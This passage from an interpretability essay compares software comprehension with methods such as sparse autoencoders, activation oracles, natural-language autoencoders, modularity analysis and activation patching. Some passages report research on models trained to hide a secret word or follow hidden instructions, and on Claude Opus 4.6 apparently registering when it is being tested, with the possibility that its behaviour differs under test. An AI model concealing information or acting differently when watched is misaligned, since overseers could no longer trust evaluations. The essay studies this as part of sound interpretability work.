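The first line computes a strength f_i for each unit in the dictionary, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line rebuilds the activation by adding up the units' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its unit's strength. The columns have length 1 because otherwise training could shrink the strengths by lengthening the columns. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the constant λ times the total strength of the active units. Some later versions drop this last term and allow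 only a fixed number of units to be active.

In the triangle example, a dictionary with the three feature directions can represent code with one unit at strength 1. A dictionary with units that point both ways along each of the two neurons would also reconstruct the activation perfectly, but it would need two units for code, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87. These add up to 1.37 rather than 1, so the loss is lower for the dictionary that matches the network's own features.

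This is encouraging, but the loss only favors having few active units. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it would be just as low if nobody could interpret the directions. People can interpret many of the directions that sparse autoencoders find, but it is less clear whether these are the network's own variables, because training a second autoencoder often gives a different set.

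Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders can learn different features even if they differ only in the random numbers used to start training. For autoencoders with about 131,000 units trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across such runs.

The units found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved units from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the added units captured information that the smaller dictionary had missed, while others only represented what it already contained in finer detail. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions of another and found that many units broke down further. A unit for Einstein, for instance, broke down into units for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous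 person".

A third problem is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a dictionary has one unit for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both apply to "short". If their directions are at right angles and each is active at strength 1, together they add 2λ to the loss. A single unit that points halfway between them can represent the same activation at a strength of about 1.41, which adds only 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to build the first letter into the unit for "short" and keep the S unit inactive on that word. The S unit is then active on most words that begin with S but not on a few, and its label doesn't show these exceptions.

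Not all of this counts against sparse autoencoders, because programmers also divide the same data more or less finely. Hofmeister and colleagues describe a drawing function with six inputs, `x`, `y`, `size`, `r`, `g` and `b`, that could be rewritten with three, `point`, `size` and `color`. Both divisions are correct, and someone who knows one can work out the other. The Einstein unit may be a similar case. Absorption is worse, because a program would have a bug if its variable `isPrimeNumber` were false for a few arbitrary primes. Disagreement between training runs is worse still if neither dictionary can be translated into the other, because chance then determines which division researchers get.

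Sparse autoencoders are therefore a good way to find candidate variables but not a working analogue of variable recovery. They also leave the operations between variables hard to follow. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical feature combines very many neurons, so tracing its effects through an MLP layer produces enormous circuits. Attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a particular input, make the tracing easier but still depend on the chosen dictionary of features.

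### Dividing the weights instead

Some researchers divide the weights rather than the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write all of a network's weights as a sum of components, each the same size as the full set:

θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components trained to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each must be simple, meaning that it involves few directions in the activations. This is like sorting a program's instructions by the job they do instead of sorting its memory by what it holds. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method easier to scale. It trains a function to estimate which components each input needs, then weakens the others by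 random amounts to check that the output stays the same.

The first condition ties the result to the network more closely than a sparse autoencoder does, because the components must account for every weight. In tests on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, the methods found those mechanisms. That is better evidence than a set of readable features, but it comes from toy models. The conditions also do not fully determine the components. Researchers still decide how to balance simplicity against using few components, and a different balance may divide the same weights differently.

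### Labels for individual features

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of candidate features, too many to label by hand. A common solution is to show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask what they have in common. A scoring step then tests whether someone who has only the label can predict where the feature will be active in other text. Šekrst and Geld trace the procedure to OpenAI researchers, who used it on the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023.

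The score measures how well the label describes when the feature is active. Those researchers acknowledged that it cannot distinguish a label that captures what the feature does from one that captures something correlated with it. Suppose a feature responds to numbered clauses, and almost all the numbered clauses in the test data come from contracts. The label "legal text" would score well, but it would fail on a set of numbered game rules, and anyone who used the feature to monitor legal advice would get false alarms.

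A plausible label can also come from the labeller's general knowledge rather than from the network. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a small network that sorts photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset. Claude found that the network's outputs fell into two groups, corresponding to vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles had new positions. Claude still found the right groups but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, which suggests that it was relying on the standard order. Ahmed ran this test only once, but the method is good because it changes the correct names without making the old ones seem less plausible.

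### Putting whole activations into words

Newer systems skip the dictionary and describe an entire activation in ordinary language. One kind is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and they insert the activations at these placeholders. If h_i is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v_i is the one under study, the new value is:

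h_i' = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖

The rescaling gives both vectors the same length, so that the oracle can handle activations from different layers. The researchers then train the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answers questions about instructions the model received, such as what tone to adopt. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

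In each case the training data provides the correct answer, much as the original source code provides the correct variable names for DIRE. But these answers are about the text rather than the model. An oracle could reconstruct the text from the activations and base its answer on it, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls a text-inversion confound. The oracle's answer would then be something a reader could infer from the text, whether or not the model had inferred it.

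The secret-word test of Karvonen and colleagues is better in this respect. Other researchers had trained models to give hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it, and the word did not appear in the prompts. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models of this kind. It named the word only 21 per cent of the time, but the best earlier method that used the model's internals did so 4 per cent of the time. On a task with hidden instructions, the difference was smaller, at 59 against 52 per cent. The oracle therefore does get some information from the activations.

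An activation oracle's wrong answers are hard to spot. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites a study of oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the activation may still represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts.

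Natural-language autoencoders do without questions and known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a few short pieces of text, and a reconstructor has to turn the text back into the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for the second copy. Since nobody knows what an activation encodes, researchers cannot check a description directly, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They report the accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

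FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the mean over many examples. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Without initial training, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained the verbalizer to imitate these descriptions. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the original style helped keep the text readable. The verbalizer therefore begins by copying another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

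Šekrst and Geld object that the score tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it is true, just as a shelf number can identify a box without describing its contents. The results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly support this objection. The descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same as training improved the reconstructions. For a passage on Korean history, for example, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

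Other experiments give better evidence that the descriptions can be right. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, computed how this changed the reconstructed activation, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. An early version of the model also sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

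The descriptions are harder to check when they concern what a model believes. The researchers used them to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and the measure fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation would show the same pattern if it merely registered artificial wording or the format of a test. Their reply is persuasive because the experiment shows that the activation tracks some difference between tests and ordinary use, and "belief" is one of several names that fit.

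Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests in which the right answer is known independently. One test is to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The small model Qwen3-8B usually answered such questions more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. The descriptions thus revealed information that the model contained but did not output when asked directly.

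In another test, the task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which the researchers established by removing the hint and running the model again. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. On two other tests, it rose at first and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept getting better. This supports Šekrst and Geld's objection, because beyond a certain point the training rewarded something other than useful descriptions.

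Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims about the text and penalising it for false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate when done briefly at the end of training, but when done throughout, it made the descriptions vague and hedged, which avoids false claims without adding information. The method works only for claims that someone can check against the text. For these claims, activation-to-text systems come close to a working equivalent of name recovery. Their statements about a model's plans or beliefs are useful hypotheses, but a researcher who accepts them without a separate test is in the same position as the developers who trusted `replaceChars`.

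## Do networks have modules?

Clear variables and good names help less if every part of a program depends on every other part. Programmers therefore divide programs into modules that they can write, change and read more or less separately. Nobody divides a network this way, but training might still produce parts that work separately.

### What a module hides

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed that modules help a reader only if the boundaries are in the right places. His example is a program that makes an index. For each line of text, it produces every version that results from repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then lists all the versions alphabetically. Most programmers would make a module for each step: input, shifting, sorting and output. But these modules share tables in memory, so they all depend on how the tables store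 the text. A programmer who wants to stop packing four characters into each unit of memory has to change every module.

Parnas preferred information hiding, in which each module contains a design decision that the others don't depend on. In his alternative design, only one module depends on how the program stores the lines. The others call a function, `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r* whatever the storage format. Someone reading the output module has to know what this function returns but not how it works. Parnas judged that people could understand the step-by-step design only as a whole, but could study the alternative one module at a time.

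He added that the two designs might be identical in the form a machine runs, because the boundaries exist for people. A network's weights exist only in that form. They may have no boundaries of this kind, or several divisions may fit them equally well.

### Code that crosses the boundaries

In real programs, the code for one purpose often lies in several places. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, called this a "delocalised plan" and studied what happens when readers see only part of one. They gave six professional programmers a Fortran program of about 300 lines that manages a personnel database, and videotaped them adding a command to restore a deleted record. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

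The existing delete routine adds 1 to the variable `NCHNGE`, which the documentation describes as the number of changes to the database. One programmer used this routine as a template for a restore routine. He wondered whether restoring a record was also a change, decided that it was, and copied the line. But the program uses the count only at the end of a session, to check whether the database needs saving. Restoring a record undoes a change, so his routine should have lowered the count. Because it raises the count instead, the program saves the database more often than necessary. He could have learned how the count was used from a line in the main routine, but he was not looking at that routine.

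The delete routine also sets `IREC`, the position of the current record, to 0 so that the search routine won't take a shortcut on the next command. According to the documentation, 0 meant that no such record existed, and an experienced programmer mistakenly concluded that the line only recorded this. Another programmer found the line so confusing that he traced the variable forward through the code until he discovered what it did.

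The program also contained a check that could never be triggered, because another routine had already ruled out the problem it checked for. Neither the author nor any of the readers noticed. Letovsky and Soloway warn that readers assume every piece of code does something essential, so maintainers keep adding code and seldom remove any. A study of six people can't show how common these mistakes are, but they occurred even though the program was short and some of the participants thought its documentation was better than average.

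Aspect-oriented programming tries to gather the code for a concern in one place when it would otherwise be spread over many modules. Research on it calls this spread scattering and distinguishes it from tangling, in which one module mixes code for several concerns. If 50 routines each write a line to a log, the logging code is scattered, and each routine tangles logging with its main job.

### Looking for clusters

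Maintainers who inherit a large system without a reliable description can use a tool to suggest how it divides into modules. One such tool, Bunch, starts from a dependency graph, whose nodes are parts of the program, such as files, and whose edges show which parts use which. Mitchell, in *On the evaluation of the Bunch search-based software modularization algorithm*, describes how evolutionary algorithms then search the enormous number of possible divisions for one with a high score. The usual score is:

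MQ = Σ_i 2μ_i / (2μ_i + ε_i)

Here μ_i is the number of edges inside cluster *i*, and ε_i is the number of edges between it and other clusters. A cluster contributes 1 if all its edges are internal and 0 if none are. Suppose a program has two groups of three files, every file is connected to the other two in its group, and one more edge connects the groups. Treating each group as a cluster gives a score of 1.71, with each contributing 6/7. Treating all six files as one cluster gives 1, and moving the file at one end of the connecting edge into the other group gives 1.3.

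Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used almost the same measure on networks. They treated neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the edges, then looked for the division with the lowest normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, X̄_i) / vol(X_i)

The numerator is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster X_i. The denominator sums the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in the cluster, which counts internal edges twice, so it equals 2μ_i + ε_i. Each term is therefore 1 minus the corresponding term in Bunch's score, and for *k* clusters MQ = *k* − n-cut. For a fixed number of clusters, the division with the highest MQ is also the one with the lowest n-cut.

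Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 clusters. Before training, small networks with four hidden layers had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, equivalent to a Bunch score of less than 2 out of 12. Training usually lowered the n-cut. But any network with a few large weights and many small ones clusters to some extent, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again. Mitchell likewise compared the graphs of real programs with random graphs.

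The results varied. Six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained clustered better than about 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Smaller networks often did so if their training included dropout, which switches off random neurons, or pruning, which removes small weights. An earlier paper from the same group, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports that every network trained on pictures of clothing clustered better than all 320 of its shuffled versions. On CIFAR-10 photographs, only one of ten networks did, and five clustered worse than all of their shuffled versions. Even where training helped, the networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

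Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with images that contained two handwritten digits side by side. Some networks had to add the digits, which requires recognising each one. Other networks always saw two digits that were the same, so they didn't need to process them separately. The networks that had to add the digits clustered better than the others relative to their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were no lower.

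### Do the parts have separate jobs?

A cluster of strongly connected neurons does not necessarily have a distinct function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposes testing for one by deleting one cluster at a time, measuring how much accuracy falls and how unevenly the drop is spread across classes, and comparing the results with those for random groups of neurons. If a cluster specialises in animals, for instance, deleting it should make the network much worse at recognising dogs but hardly affect its recognition of lorries.

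Later research has turned to language models, and often starts from tasks rather than connections. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1 per cent of the MLP neurons mattered most in each of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from a version of the problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. In relative terms, the separation was weakest for physical reasoning (16.0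 against 4.1 per cent) and social reasoning (7.9 against 2.0 per cent).

This is good evidence of specialisation, and the pattern held in all six models. But specialisation alone does not make these neurons modules in Parnas's sense. The study did not examine how the neurons connect, and the different groups lie mostly in the same layers, where they read from and write to the same residual stream. The results give no evidence that a reader could understand the social-reasoning neurons without understanding the rest. Ablation can also understate what a group does, because other components sometimes compensate.

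Looking at individual neurons may miss some modules. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations, in which damage to one part impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. They used small networks trained on 11 tasks, two of which were responding in the direction opposite to a signal and reporting which of two signals was stronger. In networks with a particular activation function (tanh), deleting the neurons most specialised for either of these two tasks did not cleanly separate them (the dissociation index was 0.00). Searching for a better choice of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. The researchers then rotated the coordinates, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons, and deleted groups of those instead. The index rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they also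 allowed coordinates not at right angles.

These networks have separable parts, but the parts are not separate groups of neurons, so clustering neurons by their weights would miss them. Saha and colleagues had to train the new coordinates on the two tasks they wanted to separate. Their method can therefore confirm a division that someone already has in mind, whereas Bunch is used to find one. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for non-overlapping groups of neurons that are active together. This search does not need tasks and is closer to what Bunch does.

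Software clustering can thus be applied to neural networks, but it does not yet work as well for them as it does for software. A program's maintainers can check the clusters Bunch suggests against what they know about the design. For a network, researchers have to show by ablation that the clusters have separate functions, and the clearest separations so far came from methods other than clustering the weights.

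### Scattering and tangling in a network

A feature spread over many neurons resembles scattered code, but part of the resemblance is only in the wording. Each line of scattered code is a complete instruction in a definite place, whereas a single neuron's share of a feature may mean nothing by itself. A change of coordinates can also gather the whole feature into one direction without changing what the network does, while programmers can gather scattered code only by rewriting the program. The amount of scattering also depends on how researchers measure it. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that accounts of a model's behaviour based on MLP neurons can be as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoder features. If so, neurons are less of an obstacle to interpretation than many researchers had assumed.

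Tangling resembles superposition, in which one neuron serves several features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how extensive this can be. They trained a small language model with so few active neurons that most of its neurons had a clear meaning, then trained an ordinary, denser layer to imitate one of its layers. Each neuron in the dense layer combined about 150 of the original ones. In tangled code, the statements for different concerns usually remain separate, so a maintainer can delete the logging and leave the calculation alone. But a neuron has only one activation, so changing it affects every feature the neuron serves. The closest parallel in the personnel program is `IREC`, a variable that both held a position and turned off a shortcut.

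Delocalised plans have a better counterpart in neural networks. In the circuit that continues repeated text, an early attention head copies information that an induction head later uses. The early head has no obvious purpose until one finds the induction head. Someone who studied only the early head would be like the programmer who saw where the program increased `NCHNGE` but not where it used the count.

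### Training networks to come apart

Since ordinary training leaves networks so entangled, some researchers change the training. Filan and colleagues added a penalty that falls as a network becomes easier to divide. It made small digit classifiers more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but it relies on a calculation that takes a lot of computing power for large networks. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position in space and penalised longer connections more heavily, so neurons that work together tend to end up close to each other. This produced visible modules on many simple tasks, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the idea to reinforcement learning.

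Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed connections instead of shortening them. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They increased the proportion of zeros during training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it when every other component was fixed at its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

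One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

1. An early MLP layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

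The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. This is almost a module in Parnas's sense, because a reader can check all the connections across its boundary. A circuit that counts nested brackets is less self-contained. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and other components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers still understood the circuit well enough to predict a failure. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model miss a bracket. This happened in both that model and ordinary models of similar ability.

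Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and concepts were often still spread over several components that also did other things. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with layers that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense one, the dense model output the other mark. They describe this work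 as preliminary.

The circuits may also misrepresent what the sparse models do. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication of the main results and evidence that the circuits differ from the models' true computations. This is a serious possibility because the search rewards small circuits that get the right answer, and a small circuit might do so in a way that the full model doesn't. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their ablations were an imperfect test. But the successful prediction about long lists counts in favour of the bracket circuit, since the failure also occurred in the full model.

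Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks and circuits by testing weights one at a time. They removed a weight, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 per cent. On new text, 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no verified rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

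Results from a model built by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that sparse activations may have smaller drawbacks than sparse weights. Each of the model's five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at a time. Labels that a language model wrote for 100 of these neurons predicted where they would be active with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50 per cent for guessing. The drawback was that the layers had to be eight times as wide as the dense model's. The model was also small and trained on simple children's stories, and the sparsity applied to its MLP layers, not its attention heads.

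Weight-sparse models have also grown. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters, up to 90 per cent of them zero. The sparsest therefore has about 42 million nonzero parameters, which is still within the range that Gao and colleagues found manageable. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still listed scale and computing costs as the method's main limits.

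### Are variables enough?

Olah thinks features make it possible to understand a network at all, and modularity may then make it easier, so he would not expect a lack of modules to make understanding impossible. He even calls interpretable features the ultimate kind of modularity, because each weight would then connect two features that a reader already understands, and the reader could consider that weight by itself.

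The software evidence counts against this last step. The programmer who copied `NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1` knew what the variable held and what the line did to it. He made a mistake because the reason for the line was in another routine. The tables in Parnas's step-by-step design also had a definite meaning, yet Parnas thought people could understand the program only as a whole. If professionals can misunderstand 300 lines of code with documented variables, understanding each of a language model's billions of weights would not be enough to understand the model.

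Olah is right, though, that modules depend on variables. `CHAR(r,w,c)` lets a reader ignore the storage format only if they know what a line, a word and a character are. Saha and colleagues can separate two tasks without explaining how the network performs either. The string-closing circuit is readable because the two numbers it passes on have clear meanings. But modularity may determine whether anyone can finish the work on something as large as a language model, so "easier" understates its value.

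## What does watching a network run reveal?

A maintainer who cannot tell how a program divides into modules can still run it and see which parts respond, a method called dynamic analysis. In *A Systematic Survey of Program Comprehension through Dynamic Analysis*, Cornelissen, Zaidman and colleagues selected 176 articles that use it to help people understand programs, the earliest from 1972. Interpretability researchers also learn much of what they know by running networks on chosen inputs. The methods are similar, but finding out which parts were used, the simplest thing to learn from a program's run, reveals almost nothing useful about a network.

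### What a run leaves behind

A breakpoint lets a programmer inspect the variables and the chain of calls at a chosen moment, as in Yona's search for the code that checks a serial number. An execution trace lists everything that ran, in order, and a coverage profile lists what ran but not in what order. These records show things that can't be determined from the source code alone. For instance, an object-oriented program may contain ten functions named `draw`, and often only a run shows which one a particular line calls.

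Traces are also very large. In *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization*, Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen cite an experiment in which two seconds of running C or C++ code produced a gigabyte of trace data. Much of the research therefore concerns ways to shorten or visualize traces, and the paper's own experiment tests one visualization tool.

Networks produce data on a similar scale. The language model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields about 459 million neuron activations, which take up nearly a gigabyte at two bytes each. A program's trace at least lists function names, whereas a neuron's activation has no label. It is also unclear what to record. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers seem too coarse.

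In other ways, networks are easier to watch than programs. In their survey, Cornelissen and colleagues warn of an observer effect, where a program whose parts depend on precise timing may behave differently when a tool slows it down. Recording a network's activations doesn't change them. Researchers can also repeat a run, alter one number halfway through and let the calculation continue. But the prompt can still have an observer effect. Activations in Claude Opus 4.6 differ between obvious tests and more realistic ones, and its behaviour might too.

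### Subtracting one run from another

Wilde and Scully introduced software reconnaissance in 1995 to find the code behind a user-visible function, such as a spelling checker. Eisenbarth, Koschke and Simon, in *Aiding Program Comprehension by Static and Dynamic Feature Analysis*, summarise the procedure:

1. Choose inputs that use the function.
2. Choose inputs that do not use it.
3. Run the program on both sets and record what runs.
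4. Subtract the code that ran in step 2 from the code that ran because of step 1.

Suppose a word processor produces these records:

| Test | Code that runs |
|---|---|
| Check spelling | start, open, dictionary, spell, quit |
| Complete a half-typed word | start, open, dictionary, complete, quit |
| Print | start, open, layout, quit |

Le Gear, in *Chapter 4 Software Reconnaissance*, defines several sets that such records make it possible to calculate. The common code runs in every test, and here it is {start, open, quit}. The code unique to a function *f* is everything that runs in some test with *f* and in no test without it:

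U(f) = ⋃ E(t) over tests with f − ⋃ E(t) over tests without f

E(t) is the set of code elements that test *t* runs. For the spelling checker, U is {spell}. U leaves out the dictionary, which the checker needs, because word completion uses it too. If we subtracted only the printing test, U would be {dictionary, spell}. The result thus depends on the tests, and Le Gear reports that a few simple ones work best. Developers' existing tests for catching bugs are often unsuitable, because one test may use many functions at once.

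*Dynamic Analysis of Test and Evaluation Software* (Wilde, 2001) describes a trial on real legacy code, a 2,335-line Fortran program that prepares geometric models of things like aircraft for simulations of weapons hitting them. The program can mirror a component, so users have to enter only half of a symmetrical object. Two people who did not know the program ran it on a very simple model with mirroring on, then with it off. The tool marked five areas of the code, all within about 100 lines.

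The team had found the code but could not understand it. The program writes a component to a temporary file, reads it back, and runs the same code again to produce the mirror image. Some of the marked lines had run on the first pass and others on the second, so they made no sense when read from top to bottom. The full trace eventually showed the two passes, but it did not record the variables' values, and the team never fully worked out what controlled the loop.

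Reconnaissance also cannot find anything that users cannot switch off. Wilde's example is the code that writes a record to the output file, which runs in every test. In a larger set of tests on the same program, 13.4 per cent of the code's parts ran every time. This shared code was the hardest to rewrite in a modern language.

Eisenbarth and colleagues extended the method to several related functions. They record which subprograms run in which scenarios, then group the subprograms that share the same scenarios. Their example is a drawing tool with four scenarios, each of which combines a shape with an action:

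| Subprogram | Circle, move | Circle, scale | Rectangle, move | Rectangle, scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| draw_circle | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| draw_rectangle | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| move | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| scale | | ✓ | | ✓ |

No scenario isolates moving, but `move` is the only subprogram that runs in both scenarios with a move and in neither of the others. The pattern also suggests that circles and rectangles share the code for moving, since separate code for each shape would have run in only one scenario. Formal concept analysis, a mathematical technique, finds all such groups automatically and arranges them from the most specific to the most general.

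The researchers then combined this with static analysis. Starting from the most specific subprograms, they followed the calls in the source code, ignored those that had not run, and inspected the rest by hand. They tried this on the back and forward buttons of Mosaic, an early web browser. Of its 701 subprograms, 348 ran, the static search also reached 65 of these, and six were specific to the browsing history. In another browser, Chimera, the numbers were 928, 419, 55 and 24. Mosaic kept the history in a separate component, whereas Chimera's was part of the browser's core.

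### In a network, everything runs

This procedure fails when applied directly to an ordinary, "dense" network, which multiplies its activations by nearly all its weights on every run, whatever the text. Almost the whole network is therefore common to every run, and subtracting the common part leaves almost nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) write in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* that almost every neuron affects each output.

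Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. Some of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Researchers can therefore list the experts that ran on legal texts but not on poems. But the list is coarse, because a selected expert uses all its weights, and a long text may use most of the experts. A neuron that outputs exactly zero also resembles code that did not run. Knowing which neurons output zero would be informative in the model by Korznikov and colleagues, where very few neurons can be active at a time, but most language models are not built this way.

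For most networks, researchers have to ask how much a part of the network mattered rather than whether it ran. Software researchers have made a similar change for other reasons. *Integrating Information Retrieval* notes that some later tools rank code by probability instead of using set operations.

Zhang and colleagues record each neuron's average activation over the training data, then subtract it from the neuron's activation on the inputs of interest. This filters out neurons that are strongly active on every input, much as software reconnaissance filters out common code. But they warn that a neuron with a large remaining difference may not be important, because later neurons may cancel its effect or redirect it to other outputs. Program traces have the same weakness, since code can run without affecting the result, but in a network the problem applies to nearly every component.

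The choice of what to subtract matters as much as it does for software. Instead of subtracting an average, many researchers use a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. Arora and colleagues use a standard set of unfinished sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject. After "The parents", the next word should be "are", and after "The parent", it should be "is". Most of what the network computes is the same for both prompts and cancels out.

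A neuron whose activation differs within one of these simple pairs might be responding to whether the subject is singular or plural, or just to whether the last noun is. Other pairs in the set separate these possibilities by changing only the subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like", where the last noun stays plural. This serves the same purpose as combining shapes with actions in the drawing tool.

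### Moving activations between runs

Activation patching tests whether a difference in activations affects the output. With the first pair of prompts, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The parents" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The parent".
3. Run it on "The parent" again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. Everything later in the network recalculates from there.
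4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the first run.

The measure is usually a difference between two of the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, here the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Taking the difference excludes changes that make every verb more likely. Suppose the scores are these:

| Run | "are" | "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The parents" | 12 | 9 | 3 |
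| "The parent" | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| "The parent" with one activation replaced | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Researchers then normalise the effect, so that 0 means the replacement changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the output of the first run:

effect = (m_patched − m_second) / (m_first − m_second) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.6

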